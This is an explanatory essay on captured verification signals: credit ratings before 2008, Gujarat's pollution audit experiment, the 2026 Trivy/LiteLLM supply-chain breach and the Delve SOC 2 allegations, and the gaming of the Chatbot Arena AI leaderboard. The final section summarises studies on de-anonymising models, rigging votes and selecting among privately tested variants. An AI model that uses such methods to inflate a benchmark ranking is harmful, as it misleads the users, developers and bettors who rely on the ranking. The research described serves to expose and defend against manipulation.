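A customer could also fire an agency later. At an October 2008 hearing, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* (2009), a member of Congress cited a newspaper report that the bond insurer MBIA had fired Fitch for considering a downgrade. Fons replied that Moody's would keep publishing a rating after being fired if it had enough information.

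The three agencies' combined revenue rose from $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and Moody's had the highest profit margin in the S&P 500 for five years in a row.

### What became of the top ratings

In early 2010 only six private-sector companies in the United States had an AAA rating, according to the federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Moody's had given that rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 it rated 30 mortgage-related securities AAA every working day, and the commission found that 83% of those rated AAA that year were later downgraded.

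The Senate subcommittee's summary of its inquiry, *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), gives an even worse figure. Over 90% of the AAA ratings given to mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007 fell to junk, the grades for risky bonds. The two inquiries presumably counted different securities.

AAA mortgage securities lost far less than the downgrades suggest. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated that those sold up to 2008 had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013, although buyers of AAA bonds expected practically no losses. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which banks built largely from the lower slices of other mortgage securities, did much worse.

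A downgrade works like a revocation, and the investors who relied on these ratings could hardly ignore it. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the agencies gave investment-grade ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and CDOs in the first two weeks of July 2007. On 10 July Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds, and thousands of further downgrades followed. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, by the commission's staff, explains that where rules required high ratings, a downgrade could force an owner to sell or raise more capital. Many owners had to do so at the same time, which pushed prices down further. The Senate subcommittee called these mass downgrades the most immediate cause of the financial crisis. Falling house prices and heavy borrowing had made the banks vulnerable to the downgrades.

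### The agencies' defence

The agencies argued that ratings are only opinions. The Senate subcommittee records that S&P printed a notice telling users they "should not rely on any credit rating or other opinion" when making an investment decision. S&P's chief executive, Deven Sharma, said people had used ratings "in ways for which they were not designed", according to *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*, a report in the trade magazine Risk.

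He had a point. Many regulators read too much into ratings, which were about repayment. They assumed that an owner could always sell an AAA bond quickly, as the SEC's chairman admitted in testimony quoted in Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs*. But an insurance company that had to hold highly rated bonds could hardly follow S&P's advice to ignore the ratings, and S&P earned money from the rules that bound the insurer.

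The agencies also said that the errors in their models were honest mistakes and that "virtually no one" had foreseen the collapse. Fons agreed that nobody had a good model of risky "subprime" home loans, because these had too short a history. But S&P had reasons to doubt its ratings and opportunities to improve them. Frank Raiter, who ran its mortgage ratings until 2005, told the House committee that his team had built better models from 2.5 million and then 10 million loans, and that S&P never released them because management wanted to keep costs down. When he asked in 2001 for data on the individual loans behind one security, a manager called the request "totally unreasonable" and told him to produce an estimate anyway. In April 2007 an S&P employee told a colleague in a chat that the model did not capture half the risk of a deal that S&P rated. The colleague answered that they should not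 be rating it. The first employee replied that they rated every deal and would do so even if cows had structured it.

Investigators picked these messages from a huge number of documents, and the committee's critical witnesses were two former executives and the head of a rival agency paid by investors. Statistical studies are better evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by sellers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the seller-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which honest modelling errors would not easily explain. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that the team monitoring existing CDO ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that assigned them. The difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

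The third defence was that an agency depends on its reputation and would not risk it for a fee. Fons said that the agencies' overall record had been pretty good until then. But in October 2007 Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told his board that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality". He explained that sellers wanted high ratings and investors did not want downgrades of bonds they already owned. Investors also had few other agencies to choose from, since the big three issued about 98% of all ratings. An agency could therefore profit more from being known to sellers as lenient than from being known to investors as accurate.

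### What changed after the crisis

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree that sellers would pay for ratings upfront, so an agency could earn something from a deal even if the seller then chose a rival that offered a higher rating. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, which weakened the regulatory license. S&P later paid about $1.4 billion and Moody's about $864 million to settle government claims over their ratings.

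But sellers still chose and paid the agencies. Insurance Journal (2011) observed that Dodd-Frank had done little about this conflict of interest. The act required the SEC to study other ways of assigning agencies to complex securities, but the SEC did not adopt one. The Senate subcommittee also wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by accuracy.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and report to the state's pollution control board. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

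Plants in the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the required samples. The board considered the reports unreliable and hardly used them. Because the law required a report, plants evidently bought false ones even though few people relied on them, so capture does not require heavy reliance.

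Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants in and around the Gujarat cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued as before.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
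3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system without telling the plants' auditors. Among these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

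Many of the false readings were just below the limit. A longer report by the same researchers, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives the share of smoke-particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the new rules still reported too many readings in this range, but far fewer than before.

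Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The same auditors told the truth more often when the rules rewarded it, so the new system did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. The board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

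### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant under the new rules got all four changes, so the experiment shows that they worked as a package, but not how much each contributed. Testing every combination would take 16 groups of only about 30 plants each.

The parts probably depend on each other. Re-checks do little if the plant can still choose its auditor, because a reputation for leniency continues to bring in work. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Without re-checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee and still take money from the plant. There was some evidence that pay for accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year, but that step was not randomised separately, and the auditors had also had a year to get used to the re-checks.

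In a parallel experiment, the researchers roughly doubled government inspections at a random half of the plants, from two a year to four, and found no significant fall in pollution. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a later paper by the same researchers and their co-authors, concluded that the extra inspections were poorly targeted. Inspectors sent to random plants found fewer extreme polluters than the board found when it chose where to look. Assigning auditors at random helped because it took the decision away from the plants, but random selection did not help in deciding which plants to inspect, because it ignored what the board already knew.

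### Did the reform last?

The board adopted random assignment across Gujarat in 2015. J-PAL explains that software now matches auditors and plants, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom, and plants pay a fixed fee. This account, last updated in 2022, does not mention re-checks or pay for accuracy in the statewide system. Without these safeguards, a plant could try to bribe whichever auditor the software sends. No published study seems to have re-measured pollution to check whether the statewide audits are accurate.

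Gujarat has since begun to rely less on visiting auditors. Instruments in factory chimneys now send continuous readings of particle emissions to the board, and in Surat the state uses these readings to run a market in pollution permits. In a randomised trial, plants in this market emitted 20 to 30% less than plants under the ordinary rules. The readings don't depend on an auditor's judgement, but somebody still has to make sure that plants don't tamper with the instruments.

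### Why logs and revocation miss a captured issuer

A complete record of certificates would have exposed the ones DigiNotar's intruder made, because the company had never meant to issue them. This check fails when the issuer itself is captured, since it intends every signal it issues. Moody's published its AAA ratings, and a transparency log would have shown only that they all came from Moody's. Revocation doesn't help either until somebody knows which ratings are wrong, and the agency that has to withdraw them was paid to grant them.

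Published records can still give grounds for suspicion. Anyone reading the Gujarat audits could have noticed that many readings fell just under the limit. Plants that cut their pollution only as far as the law required would have produced the same pattern, but the re-checks ruled out that explanation by measuring the pollution again.

A credit rating is much harder to re-check than a pollution reading. Re-checkers can take another sample from a chimney within days, but losses on a mortgage security may take years to appear. Until then, they can only repeat the analysis, possibly with the same bad data. Re-checkers also have to be independent. In Gujarat they were colleges licensed to audit a different class of plant, so none of the plants they visited were their customers.

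## Trivy, LiteLLM and Delve, 2026: a compromised scanner and disputed security certificates

Software companies, like Gujarat's factories, choose and pay their own auditors, and many also run automated security checks on their code. In March 2026 both kinds of check came into question at LiteLLM. Intruders hijacked Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used, stole the company's publishing credentials and released malware under its name. The company's security certificates did not cause the attack, but they had come into doubt days earlier, when an anonymous author accused Delve, the start-up that reportedly handled them, of faking the evidence behind such certificates for hundreds of customers.

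### From the scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy, a free program maintained by Aqua Security, searches software for known vulnerabilities. Teams often run it in a *pipeline*, an automated series of steps that tests, packages and publishes a new version of their software. The publishing step needs passwords and access tokens, known as secrets. If all the steps share one environment, the scanner can read these secrets too, although it doesn't need them.

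The attack began in late February, when intruders exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's automated systems and stole a privileged token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, so the intruders kept their access.

On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of an add-on that runs Trivy in pipelines, so that the labels pointed to malicious code. Teams whose pipelines used one of those labels got the new code without changing anything. The code collected secrets and then let the normal scan run, so users saw the results they expected. The Trivy team responded within about three hours, but Aqua Security told users to treat as compromised any pipeline that had run the add-on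 during a period of about twelve hours.

GitHub, which hosts Trivy's code, displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions, meaning that nobody could change those releases any more. Aqua Security thinks the intruders may have altered the releases before locking them, in which case the badge was accurate but did not show that the code was original. The intruders had copied the original authors' names and dates but not GitHub's digital signatures, so a team that checked signatures could have spotted the change.

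On 22 March the intruders got back in and published two more malicious versions. *Trivy supply chain compromise* (Docker, 2026) warned everyone who had downloaded the affected versions from Docker's software library between 19 and 23 March that the intruders might have their secrets.

LiteLLM's pipeline was among those that ran a compromised copy of Trivy. The company's software gives developers a single interface to more than 100 AI models. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, somebody uploaded a malicious version of it to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and soon afterwards uploaded a second. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that both versions searched the user's computer for passwords, keys and cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address. The intruders had uploaded the finished packages directly to PyPI, so anyone who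 inspected LiteLLM's public source code would have found nothing wrong.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), named three weaknesses that let the intruders in. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, the publishing credentials in it were long-lived, and the pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to use. They described the link to Trivy as their current understanding. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives the same sequence of events, but it may be based on LiteLLM's account.

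The malware was discovered because a bug in it crashed a computer and Callum McMahon, a researcher at the firm FutureSearch, traced the cause, according to TechInformed. FutureSearch says it was the first to report the problem to PyPI. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed up much longer.

### Who was harmed

Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. TechInformed reports almost 3.5 million downloads of LiteLLM on a single day a week later, a rate of nearly 100,000 in 40 minutes. Many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions, and one pipeline may download the same package many times a day. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, lists more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines. Even if those figures are right, exposure to the malware does not mean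 that anything was stolen.

The best-known victim is Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and Mercor did not immediately respond to The Record's questions about the claim. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the intruders had also reached the AI companies' data and details of their secret projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed.

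An AI company that relied on Mercor could have kept its own systems secure and still lost data. Mercor relied on LiteLLM, which relied on Trivy, a scanner the AI company may never have heard of.

### Why a scanner is worth attacking

In the inequality p × n × v > c, n is high for a widely used scanner because one break-in reaches every pipeline that runs it. v is also higher because some of the secrets in those pipelines let the attacker publish other people's software. LiteLLM's credentials were far more useful to the intruders than anything else they could have stolen from LiteLLM, because the credentials let them reach LiteLLM's users.

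The intruders exploited the scanner's access to secrets rather than people's trust in its findings. They didn't need a false scan result, whereas the DigiNotar intruder wanted false certificates. The scanner probably went on finding vulnerabilities correctly, and any other program in the same environment would have given the intruders the same access. A parallel attack on KICS, another security scanner, suggests that they may have been targeting scanners in particular, but two cases are weak evidence.

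Most of the repairs reduce what a compromised tool can reach. LiteLLM set out to run its tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, and to replace its long-lived credentials with ones that expire quickly. It released a clean version on 30 March and began signing its packaged server software so users can verify where a copy came from.

Users can also protect themselves by specifying exactly which version they want. That was enough for LiteLLM users, because the intruders added new versions and left the old ones alone. Users of Trivy's add-on would have needed to specify the code's cryptographic fingerprint instead, because the intruders moved the labels of the old versions.

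LiteLLM also plans to wait for a while before adopting new versions of third-party software. Anyone who had waited one day would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases. But waiting works only if someone else installs the new version first, since the malware was discovered when it crashed a machine that had installed it. Waiting also delays security fixes.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

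When the malware struck, LiteLLM advertised on its website that it was certified under SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Large customers often require one or both certifications before buying software.

SOC 2 is an examination designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A licensed accountant examines the safeguards, called controls, that a company uses to protect its customers' data. One control might be to cancel a former employee's access within a day. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

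The company and its accountant can choose which of five subjects to examine: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correct processing of data. Two suppliers with SOC 2 reports may therefore have had different examinations. For this reason Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is not a certification and that a badge is misleading. She argues that what matters is the report, which describes the controls and gives the accountant's opinion of them. She considers its level of assurance comparable to that of a financial audit.

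ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. A company gets a certificate after an independent audit finds that it meets the standard.

Neither guarantees that a company is secure. A SOC 2 accountant tests particular controls over a past period, usually by sampling, and intruders can take over a supplier's scanner the month after. An attentive examiner might have questioned LiteLLM's shared environment or its long-lived credentials, and the SOC 2 criteria cover how a company manages its suppliers. But a company could pass an honest examination and still suffer this attack, so the attack is no evidence that LiteLLM's reports were false. Apostol likewise notes in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that such audits do not by themselves keep out malware that arrives through other people's software.

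Buyers often treat a SOC 2 report as more than that. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing departments that demand one and look no further once the supplier hands it over.

### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023 to sell software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and similar documents. Delve promised to use AI to do this in days instead of months. By 2025 investors valued the company at $300 million.

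In March 2026 a customer writing under a pseudonym, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused it of fraud. The article grew out of a spreadsheet with links to customers' confidential audit reports, which Delve had allegedly left open to the public. DeepDelver alleges that:

- Delve's software supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, which customers only had to accept;
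- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and the audit firms signed them without an independent examination;
- more than 99% of its recent customers went through just two audit firms;
- a public page listing a customer's security measures was complete before the customer had done any work.

An analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports found nearly identical standard text, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports had identical conclusions, with the same word missing from one sentence. The figures appear in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the cybersecurity research firm IANS.

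Delve denies the allegations. It says that it does not conduct audits or issue reports, that independent licensed auditors alone are responsible for the final opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It describes the ready-made evidence as standard templates. Four days after its first denial, it offered customers free repeat audits and security tests, which a company might do whether or not it had done anything wrong.

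Identical wording alone is weak evidence of fraud. Accountants use standard language in their opinions, and the same word missing 259 times shows that the reports came from one template, but doesn't show that the tests were skipped. The allegation that conclusions existed before the observation period ended is more serious, because nobody could know by then whether the controls had worked throughout. The allegation that auditors marked controls as effective without evidence is also more serious. An investigator would need the auditors' working papers and the dates on them to settle either allegation.

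DeepDelver also admits that their company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them. The company now has good reason to blame Delve, but the admission is against its own interest, which makes that part of the story easier to believe. DeepDelver also describes bargaining Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a security test included.

If the allegations are true, this is a form of capture in which the auditor depends on the software vendor, as well as the audited company, for work. An auditor who gets most of his customers from one vendor cannot easily tell those customers that the vendor's evidence is worthless.

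MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, quietly dropped it. LiteLLM announced on 30 March that it would seek new SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports with help from independent auditors and Vanta, another software vendor. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations by early December 2026.

### What the accountants' institute has done

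In February, before the allegations, the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, published *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, in which accountants complained that some software vendors promised reports within weeks or even hours and pressured audit firms to cut corners. One accountant said that any five reports from certain firms would be "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". These accountants compete with the cheap firms, so they have a commercial as well as a professional interest in complaining.

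The pattern was hard for customers to see because SOC 2 reports are confidential. A buyer who receives one report can't tell that hundreds of others contain the same sentences. Outsiders could compare the reports only after a leak, whereas anyone can search the public logs of web certificates.

Peer reviewers can make the same comparison without a leak. US accounting firms that do this work must periodically have another firm review its quality. In May the AICPA advised reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 engagement was often not enough. If they see warning signs such as implausibly short timelines, they may compare the reports from several engagements, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). The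 institute also planned, from 1 June, to contact the reviewers of firms that do SOC 2 work.

New firms can avoid this check for a while. Pearlman, in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, points out that a firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. Until then it can truthfully advertise that it is enrolled, and customers may assume that somebody has checked its work. People could keep avoiding review by closing one firm and opening another. Pearlman works for a company that sells supplier-risk analysis, but the timing follows from the AICPA's own rules. He also reports that the AICPA promised in a notice to act against any members involved if they had broken professional standards or worked without a licence.

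In April, the institute's guidance on ties between auditors and software vendors addressed the alleged conflict of interest. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence, including deadlines set by the vendor, packages in which the vendor fixes the audit fee, and heavy reliance on one vendor for referrals. An auditor who cannot reduce a serious threat to an acceptable level must decline the work.

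The AICPA is also revising the criteria for SOC 2. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a new version of the criteria that accountants use to judge controls (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it proposed changes to how a report describes the company's systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Better criteria could make an honest report more useful, but they can't stop an auditor from signing a report without doing the tests.

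### Do seals attract the wrong companies?

A seal granted after little checking may mislead buyers. In 2006 Benjamin Edelman tested this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*. He compared websites that had a well-known privacy seal, sold by a company called TRUSTe, with other popular sites.

Edelman judged the sites by their ratings from SiteAdvisor, which automatically downloaded programs from each site to check for spyware and entered a new email address into its forms to see how much spam arrived. By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. A significant difference remained when he compared only sites with complicated commercial services, which might both want a seal and have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

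If few sites overall have the seal, these percentages imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely to have it as a trustworthy one:

(5.4 ÷ 94.6) ÷ (2.5 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 2.2

Economists call this *adverse selection*, meaning that an offer mainly attracts people whom those relying on it would rather avoid. Suppose, for example, that applying for a seal costs $1,000 and that there are 1,000 websites of three kinds.

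| Kind of site | Number | Gain from having the seal |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known and honest | 900 | $300 |
| Unknown and honest | 80 | $2,000 |
| Dishonest | 20 | $5,000 |

The seal isn't worth the fee to well-known sites, because visitors already trust them. If nobody checks the applicants, the other 100 sites buy it. Dishonest sites then make up 20% of those with the seal but only 2% of all sites.

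Suppose the issuer detects half of the dishonest applicants. A dishonest site still expects to gain $2,500 for its $1,000, so all 20 apply and ten succeed. Those ten make up 11% of the 90 sites with the seal, compared with an average of 2% across all sites, so the seal is worse than useless. Dishonest sites expect to lose money by applying only if the issuer catches more than 80% of them. They then stop applying, and only honest sites have the seal.

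Edelman's results for a second seal fit this explanation. BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, investigated applicants more thoroughly, and he did not find the same problem among its sites.

Edelman's study has several limits. TRUSTe mainly certified privacy policies, and a site could follow its policy while distributing software that SiteAdvisor flagged, so part of the gap may come from visitors reading too much into the seal rather than from poor checking. Edelman also advised SiteAdvisor. The comparison can't show that the seal made any site behave worse, and almost 95% of the sites with the seal passed. But later evidence supports his view that TRUSTe's checks were weak. In 2014 the company settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that, in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, it had skipped the yearly re-checks it promised.

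Unlike TRUSTe's seal, a SOC 2 report should not by itself mark a company as suspect, because when large customers refuse to buy without one, honest and well-known suppliers need it as much as doubtful ones do. Adverse selection is more likely to affect the choice of auditor. A supplier that would fail a strict examination has the most to gain from a lenient auditor, although DeepDelver's story suggests that suppliers who are merely busy also end up with one. Buyers who ask only whether a supplier has a report, and not who examined the supplier or how, give every supplier a reason to choose the quickest and cheapest auditor.

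## Chatbot Arena: a public ranking of AI models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by the votes of anyone who visits its website, whereas a SOC 2 report depends on one accountant's judgement. A visitor types in a question or task (a *prompt*) and gets answers from two models without seeing their names. After the visitor votes for the better answer, Arena reveals the names and counts the vote. The resulting score and rank are the verification signal, and Arena is the issuer, but it has to trust votes from people it doesn't know.

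### How votes become a ranking

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rank players in sports. It gives each AI model a single strength. If A has strength x and B has strength y, A beats B with probability

e^x ÷ (e^x + e^y)

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and Arena converts them to a scale like the one for chess ratings. On that scale, a model with score a beats a model with score b with probability

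1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the votes.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that models A and B have each met model C 100 times but have never met each other.

| Model | Wins against C | Losses to C | Score, if C has 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 1,070 |
| B | 64 | 36 | 1,100 |

B ranks first, and the formula predicts it would win 54% of votes against A. Suppose a supporter of A then casts ten dishonest votes for C over B. B's record becomes 64 wins and 46 losses, its score drops to 1,057, and A takes first place, although none of the ten votes involved A.

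### Who relies on the ranking

Most tests of AI models use a fixed list of questions, which can leak into training data. Arena's visitors ask new questions every day about things they want to know. Partly for these reasons, Arena became the best-known ranking of chatbots within about two years. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), such rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity and funding companies get, and ultimately what developers earn.

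Gamblers also rely on the ranking. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a market on the betting site Polymarket where people bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The market pays out according to Arena's text ranking at noon on 31 December. Struct's *Will Meta have a 1 AI model this year* shows about $1.8 million of trading on a similar question for June. Someone with no connection to any AI company can therefore profit from moving a model up or down in the ranking.

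Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. In October 2026 investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since September 2025 it has sold detailed evaluations to businesses and AI developers, including developers whose models it ranks. Rating agencies have the same conflict of interest, but Arena's is milder because the public casts the votes and Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its data. Arena still decides which models to show, how often to show them and which votes to discard. Nobody appears to have shown that paying Arena improved a customer's rank.

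### Private tests before Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. The version that had earned a high place on Arena was a different model, which Meta had labelled "Experimental" and which the public could not download. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer.

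Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) showed how much private testing had taken place. The researchers combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models with battles they had collected from the site between January and March 2025. In that period Meta privately tested 27 variants on the main ranking, and Google tested ten. A developer could see each variant's score and publish only the one it liked best. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began investigating after noticing that Arena showed one of their own models less often than its rivals.

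The companies also received unequal amounts of data. Developers can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models, which are useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Arena had also stopped showing 205 models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

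To measure how much Arena data helped, the researchers trained versions of one model on different data mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. The researchers defend the comparison on the grounds that ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's, but a correlation among models that weren't tuned for ArenaHard may not hold for one that was.

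### Why the best of many scores is too high

A score based on a few thousand votes is partly luck. Suppose a developer submits two identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and each measured score is equally likely to come out 10 points too high or 10 points too low. Both come out low a quarter of the time. Otherwise at least one reads 1,210, so the better of the two scores averages

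¾ × 1,210 + ¼ × 1,190 = 1,205

The developer gains five points by submitting the same model twice. More copies make it less likely that all of them score too low. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score is on average about 15 points too high with ten copies and about 20 points too high with 27.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the live site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is consistent with chance. Arena objected to the experiment on those grounds, but the same random variation is why choosing the better score inflates the result.

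### Arena's reply and its new rules

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena (then called LMArena) disputed how much private testing helps. It said that *The Leaderboard Illusion* had simulated the gain with an arbitrary amount of variation between models. The paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The gain shrinks as new votes arrive, because the developer selected the model using only the old votes. If a score is 20 points too high, doubling the number of votes reduces the error to roughly 10 points. By then, though, the developer may already have announced the higher score at the model's launch.

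Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable when variants really differ in quality, but a developer who picks the variant Arena's voters like best may pass over one that is better at other tasks.

The two sides also disagreed about access. Arena said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI. It put the share of open models at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it said the paper had reported. Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models separately, however, and adding these to the other downloadable models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

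Arena has since changed several rules. In September 2025 it began marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In its current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models. A developer that wants a score listed before a model's official release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

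Developers may still test several variants and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result permanently and to limit how many variants each developer can test at a time, to a number such as three. Like a certificate log, a full record would let anyone see when a winning score was the best of 27 variants.

### How many false votes would it take?

Voters don't see the models' names, which is meant to stop them from favouring a particular company. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how well this works. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words each model used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate at telling whether an answer came from a given model.

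The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to be present. These are some of their estimates, based on past votes.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts the attacker must send |
|---|---|---|
| From 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker needs so many prompts because the target model rarely appears. With a hypothetical limit of 100 prompts per account per day, moving a model from second place to first would take 450 accounts one day. The researchers warned Arena in August 2024 and worked with it on defences that make accounts more expensive to run, such as logins and tests to keep out bots.

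An attacker can also use battles in which the target doesn't appear, as in the example of A, B and C. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on about 1.7 million past votes. By manipulating every battle, an attacker could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. This requires identifying all the models, not just the target.

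Images are easier to trace to a model than text is. A distinctive style may attract voters, but it also makes the model easier to identify. Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, generated more than 150,000 images with 19 models and could identify the model behind a new image about 87% of the time, even when they didn't choose the prompt.

### Attacks without false votes

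In November 2026 Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

- *Strategic voting* is the attack with false votes. Adding up to 10,000 of them moved models up by as many as 20 places. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000.
- *Strategic nomination* means entering copies of another model that the target beats unusually often. Ten copies moved one model from 19th to 4th place, though most gains were between one and seven places.
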